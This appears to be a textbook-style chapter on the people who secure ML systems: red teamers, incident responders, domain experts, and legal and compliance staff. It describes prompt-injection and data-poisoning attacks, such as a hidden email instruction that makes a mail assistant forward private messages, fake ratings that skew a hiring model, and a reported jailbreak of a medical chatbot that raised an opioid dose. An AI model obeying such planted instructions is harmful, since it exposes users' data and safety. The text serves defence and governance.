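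A red teamer's write-up of a finding needs to give the developer the exact input, the model version and settings, the number of attempts and successes, and the damage the flaw could cause. Somebody also has to name the person who will fix it.

When a red teamer retests an attack after a fix, the number of attempts matters. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the mail assistant forward private messages in 3 tries out of 50, or 6 per cent. The developers change something, and the red teamer's next ten tries all fail. This is weak evidence that the change helped, because an attack that still works 6 per cent of the time has a 54 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. Its chance of failing 50 times in a row is about 5 per cent, so 50 failed tries would be fairly good evidence.

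Some findings cannot be fully fixed. Sinha and colleagues recommend reporting a weakness such as prompt injection as a class, and each way of exploiting it as a separate flaw. Developers can then fix that flaw and limit the damage from the next one, much as the computer industry has done with Spectre, a family of processor flaws that it cannot fully patch. Kalin and colleagues add that if a defence would make the model miss its performance targets, the team should report the unsolved attack to a review board as a known risk, which at least makes accepting it a deliberate decision.

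The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and that results can change with the red team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. Past exercises differ widely in these respects. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) groups them by size, from fewer than 100 testers to more than 1,000, and the testers range from expert red teamers to crowdworkers. A report of no findings is therefore useful only if it records who tested the model, for how long and with what access.

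### The incident responder

Ordinary monitoring checks for crashed servers, failed logins and unusual traffic. If a hidden instruction makes the mail assistant forward a customer's messages, monitoring may show none of these, because the assistant uses its own valid credentials and the server records a successful request. A poisoned spam filter also responds quickly and without technical errors. Majumdar and colleagues say that many organisations track basic technical measures but miss slow declines in a model's performance and changes in its behaviour.

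The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, has published guidance on what to record instead. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends logging, for each request:

- who made it, when, and in which session
- the full input and output
- the model's name and version
- the documents the model retrieved and the tools it called
- the amount of text, the response time and the model's confidence

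With these records, the responder could see the malicious email and the command to forward messages in the same session. The responder needs the full output because a language model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. CoSAI also advises tracking which user inputs end up in training data. Without this tracking, nobody can tell whether an attacker's messages have affected later models.

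CoSAI's framework is for language models and the agents and search systems that use them, so other teams have to adapt it. For example, a spam filter calls no tools, but its log would need the sender, the score and any label the customer added later. Such logs take up storage and contain private mail. CoSAI suggests deciding at the design stage what to keep, and that decision also involves privacy staff.

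The responder has to save evidence before stopping the attack. Resetting the assistant's memory may remove a planted instruction, but it also destroys the proof that somebody planted it. CoSAI therefore recommends first copying the logs, the model's weights and the database of documents that the model searches. It also warns that attackers may target the AI tools used in the investigation. For example, a language model that summarises the logs will read the attacker's text and might obey it, so the responder should run that model in an isolated environment.

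### Telling an attack from drift

An incident responder cannot tell from a drift alarm alone whether someone is attacking the system. CoSAI lists data poisoning, ordinary changes in the data and the gradual decline of a model as possible causes of the same signal. Low model confidence is also ambiguous, since it may result from either manipulation or a difficult input.

For the spam filter, the responder can ask the ML engineer to run the messages that customers complained about through both the current model and an older one. If the older model blocks them and the current one lets them through, the retraining caused the problem. The cause could be poisoned labels or an innocent mistake in the data pipeline. If both models let them through, the mail has probably changed, either because spam in general has changed or because somebody designed the messages to evade the filter. This test works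 only if the provider has kept an older model that can still run.

The responder then looks for signs of intent, such as the cluster of new accounts in the fake-invoice case, dozens of slightly different versions of the message sent beforehand, or one person profiting from the mistakes. Ordinary drift tends to affect many unrelated senders, but an attacker who skews the model slowly can still make the attack hard to tell from drift.

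CoSAI's recommended response team includes ML engineers, data scientists and security analysts who know about AI, along with legal, business and communications staff. But its sample chart of responsibilities assigns the technical investigation to the ML engineer and has no column for a security analyst or a data scientist. A company that copied the chart could leave the ML engineer to investigate their own pipeline, with nobody assigned to look into any suspicious accounts.

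CoSAI recommends rehearsing every three months with tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined attack, and practising the technical work separately. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, refined its playbook for AI incidents through two tabletop exercises that Microsoft and the data company Scale AI hosted. The mail provider could start its rehearsal with one customer's complaint about a fake invoice that triggered no alarm, and time how long the responder takes to find which version of the filter let the invoice through.

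## What domain experts contribute

Domain experts can judge four things that their colleagues mostly cannot: which wrong answers do damage and how much, whether data and labels are plausible, which attacks would be worthwhile for an attacker, and whether an odd output is an error, an attack or a real change in the world. For example, an incident responder can find out which version of a spam filter let an invoice through, but may need a fraud specialist to say whether the invoice is fake.

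Companies often underuse domain experts. OpenSSF leaves them off its map of roles. Ren and colleagues cite research by Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, who found that AI projects often confined domain experts to collecting data and rarely involved them in design or decisions.

### A clinician: which wrong answers do damage

A data scientist can count a medical chatbot's wrong answers, but a simple count gives them all equal weight. For example, the chatbot might tell the parents of a feverish child to offer fluids and let the child rest. That is reasonable advice for most children but dangerous for a baby under three months old with a temperature above 38°C, who needs emergency care. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to illustrate an answer that leaves out something critical.

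Ranking errors by harm rather than by how often they occur can change which ones a team fixes first. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) had clinicians, students and technical professionals test ChatGPT on realistic clinical tasks. Inappropriate answers were more common for fact-checking requests (23.9 per cent of 280 answers) than for treatment plans (16.1 per cent of 448). But 33 of the treatment answers (7.4 per cent) could have harmed a patient who followed them, compared with 5 of the fact-checking answers (1.8 per cent).

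The clinician uses this ranking to give the data scientist a separate limit for each kind of error, such as no missed emergencies in 500 test questions about infants, with a looser limit for vague advice about a cough. The clinician also uses it to give the red teamer a list of outcomes worth trying to cause. A clinician can also estimate how many ordinary errors are as bad as one successful attack, the figure most needed for Raff and colleagues' comparison of robust and ordinary models.

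### An equipment operator: whether data and labels are plausible

In a hypothetical example, a factory trains a model to predict when its pumps will fail, using readings of vibration, temperature, pressure and motor current. The data engineer confirms that no readings are missing, all fall within the sensors' range, and the file's hash matches.

An operator who has run the pumps for years looks at a sample of sensor readings and finds two problems. First, a pump's motor current drops to zero while its outlet pressure stays at full. A second pump on the same pipe could keep the pressure up, but this pipe has only one. Second, a bearing warms from 40°C to 90°C in a second, although a heavy steel bearing takes minutes to heat up. Either a sensor is faulty or somebody has replaced the real readings.

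The labels have a less obvious fault, because the data engineer took the date of each failure from the repair orders, which mechanics file several days after a pump starts to go wrong. The worst vibration in the dataset is therefore labeled "normal". Even without an attack, the model would learn to ignore the warning signs that a saboteur would want it to ignore.

The operator can turn some of this knowledge into rules, such as a maximum rate at which a bearing can heat up, and the data engineer can check every new batch against them so that the operator doesn't have to read all the data. The rules cover only faults the operator has thought of, so somebody who knows the pumps should still look at a sample from time to time.

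### A fraud analyst: which attacks would pay

Suppose a red teamer finds two ways to get fraud past a bank's card-fraud model. The first works for 60 per cent of fraudulent restaurant payments, and the second for 5 per cent of fraudulent gift-card purchases. By success rate, the first weakness is twelve times worse.

A fraud analyst would first ask what the thief gains. A thief who tries to buy a $200 gift card with each of 1,000 stolen cards would get 50 gift cards, and could resell them for perhaps $7,000 at 70 per cent of their value. The same thief could get 600 restaurant meals but could not resell them. The restaurant payments may still be the more urgent problem, because some fraudsters set up their own businesses. A fraudster who owns the restaurant can charge the cards without serving any food, and 600 payments of $200 come to $120,000. The analyst therefore asks the data scientist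 to test the restaurant trick on merchants that opened in the past few months.

In medicine, an attacker might want drugs that sell on the street. The security firm Mindgard got the health company Doctronic's chatbot to triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). Mindgard tested the public chatbot, not the separate version that renews prescriptions under an agreement with the state of Utah. Doctronic told MedCity News (2026) that unsafe text does not authorise a prescription, and that the Utah version is not allowed to renew controlled substances, start new drugs or change a treatment.

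If those restrictions hold, a drug dealer would earn nothing from the attack in Utah. A red teamer would test whether they hold, but recognizing that opioids had to be on the list of exclusions took knowledge of medicine and the drug trade.

### A network engineer: error, attack or real change

Suppose a mobile operator uses a model to watch its network for unusual traffic. At ten o'clock on a Saturday night, the model reports that phones in one district are sending 20 times the usual number of connection requests. A security engineer might suspect a flood of requests meant to overload the network. A telecom network engineer knows several other causes and what each would look like:

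| Possible cause | What the network engineer would expect to see |
|---|---|
| A concert has just ended | Many kinds of phone with valid subscriptions, and the load soon moves towards roads and stations |
| A phone maker has released a faulty update | One model of phone, in many districts at once |
| A data feed has broken | The base stations' own counters show no surge |
| Someone is attacking the network | Repeated requests from a few devices or false identities, with little growth in calls or data |

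A wrong guess about what caused a surge in requests is harmful. If the security engineer blocks requests that came from a concert crowd, thousands of people lose service and some may be unable to call for help. If everyone assumes the surge came from a concert, an attacker can time the next flood to coincide with one. The network engineer can guard against that by comparing the surge with those at earlier concerts of a similar size.

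The engineer's verdict also becomes a label if the operator retrains the model on past incidents. If the engineer records a real attack as a concert, the retrained model will learn to ignore attacks of that kind. A security engineer would struggle to reach the verdict alone, because three of the table's four rows depend on knowing how phones and networks normally behave.

### Studies in which experts tested AI systems

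Nearly all of the published evidence on testing by domain experts comes from medicine. Ren and colleagues came across two people who tested AI in textile manufacturing but left them out, because their work concerned substandard cloth rather than harm to users. Three medical exercises give the most detail:

| Study | Testers | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals | 376 prompts, 1,504 answers | 20.1 per cent inappropriate |
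| Balazadeh and colleagues | 46 people, 18 of them with a clinical background | Prompts that the groups devised in about two hours | 32 prompts with harmful answers; no error rate |
| Draelos and colleagues | 15 doctors | 222 questions, 888 answers | 21.6 to 43.2 per cent problematic; 5 to 13 per cent unsafe |

Chang and colleagues gave each prompt to four versions of ChatGPT, and six medically trained reviewers checked the answers again. The share of inappropriate answers ranged from 16.5 per cent for GPT-4 to 25.8 per cent for GPT-3.5. The participants were trying to make the models fail, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use.

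The reviewers' comments are more informative than the rates. One prompt described a woman with chest pain whose heart tracing lacked a sign called ST elevation, and GPT-4 ruled out the type of heart attack that the sign indicates. A reviewer pointed out that the sign can take hours to appear, so a later tracing might show it. In another case, the model cited three real papers with the right authors and journals, but none supported its advice. A layperson could have missed this by checking only that the papers existed.

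In *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues (2025) divided their participants into 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert. The clinicians described their daily work, and the groups looked for tasks where a language model might be used and wrote prompts for them. One participant gave GPT-4o the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and the model reported a significant improvement. Because the groups recorded only failures, nobody can calculate how often the models failed.

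The study by Draelos and colleagues is the most useful of the three for estimating how often patients get bad advice. The doctors judged answers to questions that people might type into a search engine, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. "Problematic" meant worse than the written answer of a board-certified doctor in the relevant specialty, and "unsafe" meant that part of the answer could harm a patient who acted on it. Anthropic's Claude had the lowest rates of both, while Meta's Llama had the highest rate of problematic answers and tied with GPT-4o for the highest rate of unsafe ones.

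Only one doctor judged the answers to each question, so a stricter group of doctors might have produced quite different rates. The ranking of the chatbots is more reliable, because the same doctor judged all four answers to a question.

All three studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. A newer model can also be less safe on a given question. Chang and colleagues found 81 prompts, 21.5 per cent of the total, that GPT-3.5 answered appropriately and at least one later version did not. Some of these differences may be chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Balazadeh and colleagues repeated their prompts two to four months later, and many of the failures did not recur, in some cases even on the same model. Expert testing therefore goes out of date, and a team that changes its model has to repeat at least some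 of it.

### Experts compared with crowdworkers and software

Few studies directly compare experts with other testers. None of the three medical exercises had a control group of laypeople working on the same task. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviewed 228 works on red teaming, 38 of which used human testers. But its own experiment varied only the instructions given to an automated attacker, so it could not measure what expertise adds.

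The evidence that experts are needed to grade answers is somewhat better. Draelos and colleagues cite a study by Diekmann and colleagues that found automated measures of quality correlated poorly with medical experts' judgements of safety. They also criticise HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, because it penalises an unsafe statement only if a clinician listed it in advance for that question. No one could list every way to give bad advice. Even *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), which automated the attacks, used doctors to review the failures and decide what they meant.

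It is unclear whether experts also *find* more failures. A fair test would give doctors, crowdworkers and an automated tool the same model and budget, and have other doctors judge the results without knowing who produced them. My guess is that crowdworkers would find many failures and doctors would do well at finding those that look like good advice.

### The limits of expertise, and the usual remedy

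Expert time is expensive. If a doctor needed five minutes for each answer, the 888 answers that Draelos and colleagues collected would take 74 hours, and a new version of the model would take another 74. Chang and colleagues found that subtle errors take longer. *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a project to make a medical language model safer, paid 160 doctors from 14 specialties to review material over two months. Forty-seven per cent of them were in their first or second year of residency, so even a large budget may buy mostly junior expertise.

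Experts also disagree, and the raw rate of agreement can hide it. Suppose two doctors each call 80 per cent of a chatbot's answers acceptable. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 68 per cent of the answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A team can have two experts grade a shared sample, calculate kappa, which measures their agreement beyond chance, and send the disputed cases to a third. If two doctors agree on 80 per cent of the answers and would agree on 68 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If kappa is low, the definition of harm probably needs work before anyone grades the rest.

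Knowing a field does not teach someone to think like an attacker. Balazadeh and colleagues told their participants to assume that the user meant well, and Draelos and colleagues used ordinary patients' questions. Both were sensible choices for finding medical errors, but neither exercise shows that a doctor would think to hide an instruction in a referral letter.

Teams usually pair the expert with a red teamer. Ren and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that manual testing takes both knowledge of the field and skill at probing models. A pharmacist, for example, might list the drugs that people resell and the lethal doses. The red teamer then tries to make the system prescribe them, the pharmacist judges whether a real pharmacy would have filled the prescription, and the two write up the finding together. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, describes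 a broader team that combined clinicians, computer scientists and bioethicists.

The expert may help the red teamer by providing worked examples of harm. In one experiment, automated attackers succeeded more often when their instructions contained examples, and less often when the instructions contained explicit definitions of harm. Human red teamers may respond differently.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

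Utah has tried to save expert time by having doctors check an AI system closely at first and less closely later. Doctronic's system began renewing prescriptions there in January 2026 under an arrangement that lets a state office waive some state rules for companies testing AI. Doctors were to review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

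The state's own medical experts, the Utah Medical Licensing Board, strongly recommended suspending the pilot in an April letter, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen objected to the staged design itself, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

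In October 2026, the company Nolla Health started a pilot that goes further, because its system issues first prescriptions as well as refills. Adults with acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not treat severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

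| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | – | A doctor reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | – |

The company needs 95 per cent agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to move to the next stage. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different schedule, with one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. It also says the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

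Written conditions for loosening the review are a good idea, but these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. If no serious event occurs among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. If the doctors agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate of agreement could plausibly be from 89 to 98 per cent. Agreement is also easy if most patients need the same cream. The company says clinicians already agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations, but that figure would be more informative if we knew how often two doctors agree with each other. The first stage could measure this if two doctors review each case.

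The third stage would catch a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If the system makes the same mistake with five patients in a month, a random 10 per cent sample has a 59 per cent chance of missing all five. Reviewing every reported side effect reduces this risk, but only if patients notice the problem and report it.

None of these checks is designed to catch an attacker. A doctor who reviews a case afterwards may see only the answers and photographs the system received, and would probably agree with a prescription based on a convincing lie. This matters little for acne cream, because people have little reason to lie to get it. It would matter a great deal if a company used the same schedule of checks for sedatives, and doctors might still agree with the system just as often.

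The restricted list of treatments is therefore probably a better protection than the reviews. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the company to the services in its proposal and requires all parties to sign a written approval of any amendment. Before signing an amendment that adds a drug with resale value, the state could ask a pharmacist and a red teamer to try to obtain the drug using invented patients.

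## What legal, privacy and compliance staff do

The agreement that limits Nolla Health's system to certain treatments is a security control in the form of a contract. Engineers can build the limit into the software, but somebody also has to draft it, make sure it binds the company and keep proof that the company obeys it. Lawyers, privacy officers, compliance officers and auditors do this work. Colleagues often call all four "legal", but they answer different questions:

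| Job | Question it answers | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Which duties apply, and who is liable if something goes wrong? | Written advice, contracts, an opinion on whether to report an incident |
| Privacy officer | May the team use this personal data, and whom would a leak hurt? | Conditions on collecting, using and keeping the data |
| Compliance officer | What must staff do, and how can the company prove they did it? | Controls, each with an owner, and a file of evidence |
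| Auditor | Do the controls work? | An independent report to management |

The auditor most needs to be separate, because a compliance officer who audits their own controls has a reason to find that the controls work. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for American banks, calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with enough expertise to find a model's faults, independence to stay objective and standing to get the faults corrected. Internal auditors then assess whether these checks are rigorous, generally without repeating them. The guidance puts more weight on the rigour of a review than on reporting lines, so a small company could probably borrow a reviewer from another team.

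The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, makes a similar division. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities staff, money, information and computing power. Auditors need computing power too, because rerunning a large model's tests can take expensive hardware.

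Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer may not tell its data protection officer how to do the job, or add duties that create a conflict of interest. A head of security who decides which customer data to log should therefore not also be the data protection officer.

### The rules and their dates

The EU's AI Act creates the most new work, though much of it has not started. Its strictest duties cover high-risk systems, which include tools for ranking job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, including by data poisoning and evasion. The Commission's *Article 17* page lists the quality-management duties of providers, the companies that put a system on the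 market. They need written procedures for testing, data handling, record-keeping and incident reports. They also need an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, so the law requires these companies to divide up the roles.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

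Many ML systems fall outside these duties. The Act's list includes credit scoring but exempts financial fraud detection, and it does not include spam filters. The mail provider and the bank in the earlier examples would therefore have no duty under Article 15 for their spam and fraud models, although the GDPR would still apply to the personal data in them.

Banks have rules of their own. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025 and covers incident reports and contracts with technology suppliers. A bank that follows EU rules on internal governance has also met most of Article 17 of the AI Act, but it still needs the Act's procedures for managing risk, monitoring a system after release and reporting incidents. In the United States, a bank must tell its regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours. The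 Federal Reserve's guidance on models, which replaced the 2011 version in April 2026, is not enforceable and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a card-fraud model but not a chatbot that can move money.

Makers of medical devices must report serious incidents under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. In the United States, they must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. Since 2023, American law has also required makers of connected medical devices to plan how they will find and fix security flaws, and to list the software components in each device.

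California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to large frontier developers, except that a few of California's duties also cover smaller companies training models on the same scale. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the New York law covers large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and takes effect on 1 January 2027, while California's has been in force since January 2026. A hospital, bank or mail provider that trains models on an ordinary scale has no duties under either law.

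### Rights to training data

Before a data engineer collects any data, the lawyer checks whether the company may train a model on it. A licence to display photographs, for example, may not include the right to train on them. The privacy officer checks whether the company may use any personal data for training. In a non-binding cybersecurity guide, Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), recommends that the data protection officer join the planning at the design stage and attend when the team makes specific security decisions.

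Investigators may want to keep data that the privacy officer would rather delete. The logs that CoSAI recommends contain the full text of every request. Deleting them after 30 days protects customers if someone steals the logs, but it destroys evidence of an attacker skewing a model over six months. One compromise is to delete the text early and keep the account number, time and label for longer. The security engineer has to tell the privacy officer which fields an investigation would need, because a lawyer is unlikely to know.

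Permission to use data for one purpose may not cover another. The 2026 amendments let more companies use sensitive data, such as records of ethnic origin, to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. A data scientist searching the same records for signs of poisoning would need a different legal basis, because the provision covers only bias.

### Contracts with suppliers

A company that buys a model usually cannot inspect its training data. The Federal Reserve warns that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but still expects banks to understand how a purchased model works and monitor its results. A bank has the best chance of getting this information before it signs the contract.

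For high-risk systems, the amended AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider and each supplier of a model, tool or component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. If a data scientist uses an exempt library, the company probably has no promise of help and depends on its own engineers' checks.

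The Act also covers companies that turn another provider's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and ways it fails, and give access for testing. The provider doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one. A lawyer should check the supplier's terms for that restriction before the engineers start building, because finding it later could mean replacing the model.

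Besides what the Act requires, a lawyer might ask the supplier to:

- describe where the training data came from
- give notice before changing the model, so that the team can repeat its tests
- report a suspected attack within 24 hours, to a named contact
- keep its logs and share them during an investigation
- allow the company's red team to attack the service

Large suppliers often refuse to change their standard terms. The lawyer then lists the refused changes, and the security engineer designs safeguards to compensate for them. For example, if the contract lets the supplier change the model without notice, the ML engineer can run a fixed set of test questions every day to detect a change.

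### Legal cover for red teams

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, so somebody with the authority to permit the red team's attacks must sign the rules of engagement described earlier. A product manager can authorise an attack on the company's own mail assistant but not on the cloud provider's servers or on a model that another company hosts. The lawyer checks whose systems the test will touch and gets written consent from each owner.

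Some tests may break the law because of what they produce. The 2026 amendments ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material unless they have adequate safeguards, and testing those safeguards may mean trying to generate it. The preamble allows for red teaming to assess compliance, but only where national law provides a defence. The same test could therefore be lawful in one EU country and a crime in another, so the tester needs a lawyer's advice before starting.

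The red team's report also needs protection, because attackers could use it to get in. The lawyer drafts confidentiality terms for outside testers and makes sure that these do not prevent anyone from reporting a crime or talking to a regulator. American companies often have a lawyer commission the investigation of an incident, hoping that legal privilege will keep the report out of court. But in 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give the report on its data breach to customers who were suing it. The tactic can also damage security if lawyers restrict the report so tightly that the engineers who have to fix the flaw never see it.

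### Records for regulators

A regulator who examines a system two years after its release will mostly have to rely on the company's records. The AI Act requires providers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, and its automatic logs for at least six months. Much of the content comes from the ML practitioners' provenance records. The compliance officer decides which records count as evidence, where to store them and who may change them.

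Technical standards should eventually make this easier, because a company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard for quality management in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. According to the law firm CMS, a draft of that standard translated Article 17 into controls that companies could implement and audit. The draft security standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, covers data poisoning, but until it is final, companies have to decide for themselves which security measures are enough.

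Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The preamble limits this to requirements that the product's declaration of conformity covers, so the compliance officer has to check that somebody considered poisoning as well as passwords and software updates.

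### Turning one rule into tasks

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applications, and each month retrains the model on 20,000 ratings that employers have given to applicants. A dishonest recruitment agency could open trial accounts, pose as several employers and give top ratings to applications written in its own template, so that the model would learn to favour the template.

Article 15 requires the company's measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning. The lawyer, the compliance officer and the engineer each turn this requirement into a document that the next person can use.

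The *lawyer* writes a two-page memo that reaches these conclusions:

- The rule will apply from 2 December 2027, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.
- The Act refers to "unauthorised third parties", and the agency has valid accounts. The company should assume that the rule covers it anyway. AESIA's guide says that legitimate users can carry out such attacks, and so can insiders who exceed their role.
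- "Where appropriate" allows the company to leave out a measure, but it should record the reason.
- The rule sets no limit on how much poisoning may succeed, so the company has to choose one and defend it.
- Controls outside the model count. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a guide to the original proposal, explains that the duty applies to the whole system.

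The lawyer also has to watch for words that engineers use differently from the law. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes how ML researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to both accidents and attacks. Article 15 of the Act covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another, so a good "robustness score" measured on blurred scans of applications would not be evidence that the system resists poisoning.

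The *compliance officer* turns the memo into controls, beginning with a rule that no account may supply more than 1 per cent of a month's ratings. The *engineer* objects that 30 accounts could each supply 150 ratings, or 0.75 per cent, and comply with the rule while together supplying 22.5 per cent of the data. They agree to limit accounts less than six months old to a combined 2 per cent, or 400 ratings. The engineer then adds 400 false ratings to a copy of the data, retrains the model and checks whether the agency's applications rise a lot, which would mean the limit is still too loose.

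Their final documents might look like this:

| Duty | What the compliance officer writes | What the engineer writes |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | New accounts supply at most 2 per cent of ratings | The code that enforces the limit, and the result of the test with 400 false ratings |
| Detect | A recruiter and a data scientist review unusual ratings before each release | A monthly list of highly rated applications that share a template or phrase |
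| Respond | The ML engineer stops retraining within four hours of a credible alert | The time of the alert and the time retraining stopped |
| Resolve | The team can restore a clean model within a day, and rehearses this twice a year | The version restored, the ratings removed and the new test scores |
| Control for | The compliance officer reviews the limits every quarter | Each change to a limit, with the reason |

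"Control for" is vague, and the company has read it as keeping the other four measures up to date. A final standard may settle the meaning. DIN, the German standards body, has a contents page for what appears to be the same draft as *prEN 18282*. The page lists a clause on measures against data poisoning and another on accepting risks.

The *auditor* then tests whether the documents describe what happens in practice. The auditor should check that all twelve of the year's monthly reports exist, because reading only three would give a 25 per cent chance of noticing that one was missing. After that, the auditor can pick one month, ask the engineer to repeat the check from stored data, and compare the results. With permission, the auditor could also plant some false ratings in a test copy without telling the reviewers. In AESIA's worked example of a system that monitors attendance at work, the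 provider has internal reviews every quarter and an external audit every year.

### Deciding whether to report an incident

Lawyers usually have to advise on reporting before anybody fully understands the incident. The main deadlines, as of December 2026, are:

| Rule | What sets it off | Deadline for the first report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | In force |
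| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code for general-purpose models | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In use |
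| DORA | A major technology incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after classing it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware | In force |
| US bank notification rule | A computer-security incident that seriously disrupts a bank | 36 hours after determining that it happened | In force |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | A serious incident involving a device | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious threat to public health | In force |
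| US medical-device reporting | A death, a serious injury or certain malfunctions | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | In force |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident at a frontier developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident at a large frontier developer | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

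The AI Act deadlines come from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a copy of the official text that still gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until the later dates. The deadlines for general-purpose models come from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which says companies must also send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and no longer requiring reports of lower-risk breaches.

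One incident can trigger several reporting deadlines at once. Suppose a bank in the EU discovers at 6 p.m. on a Friday that a hidden instruction has made its AI assistant forward customers' messages. If the incident counts as major, DORA requires a first notice by 6 p.m. on Saturday at the latest. The GDPR notice is due by 6 p.m. on Monday. The bank needs a lawyer and a privacy officer whom the incident responder can reach at the weekend, and a list of the facts each notice must include.

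A company can report an incident before the team finishes its investigation. The GDPR allows it to supply information in stages, and the AI Act allows an incomplete first report. A provider can also report under the AI Act before it knows whether the cause is an attack or drift, because an ordinary malfunction that causes serious harm is also reportable.

Article 73 could make it harder for engineers to repair a system quickly. After a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. It is unclear whether this covers an emergency return to an earlier model. The safest order is to save the evidence, as CoSAI recommends, send a short first report, and then make the change. If people are in danger, the ML engineer should switch the system off in the meantime.

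A hospital that uses somebody else's AI system may also have to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a consultation on how the duty should work. According to the law firm Freshfields, the provider's duties pass to the user if the provider cannot be reached, for example because it has not replied within 24 hours. This is another reason to name a contact in the provider's contract.

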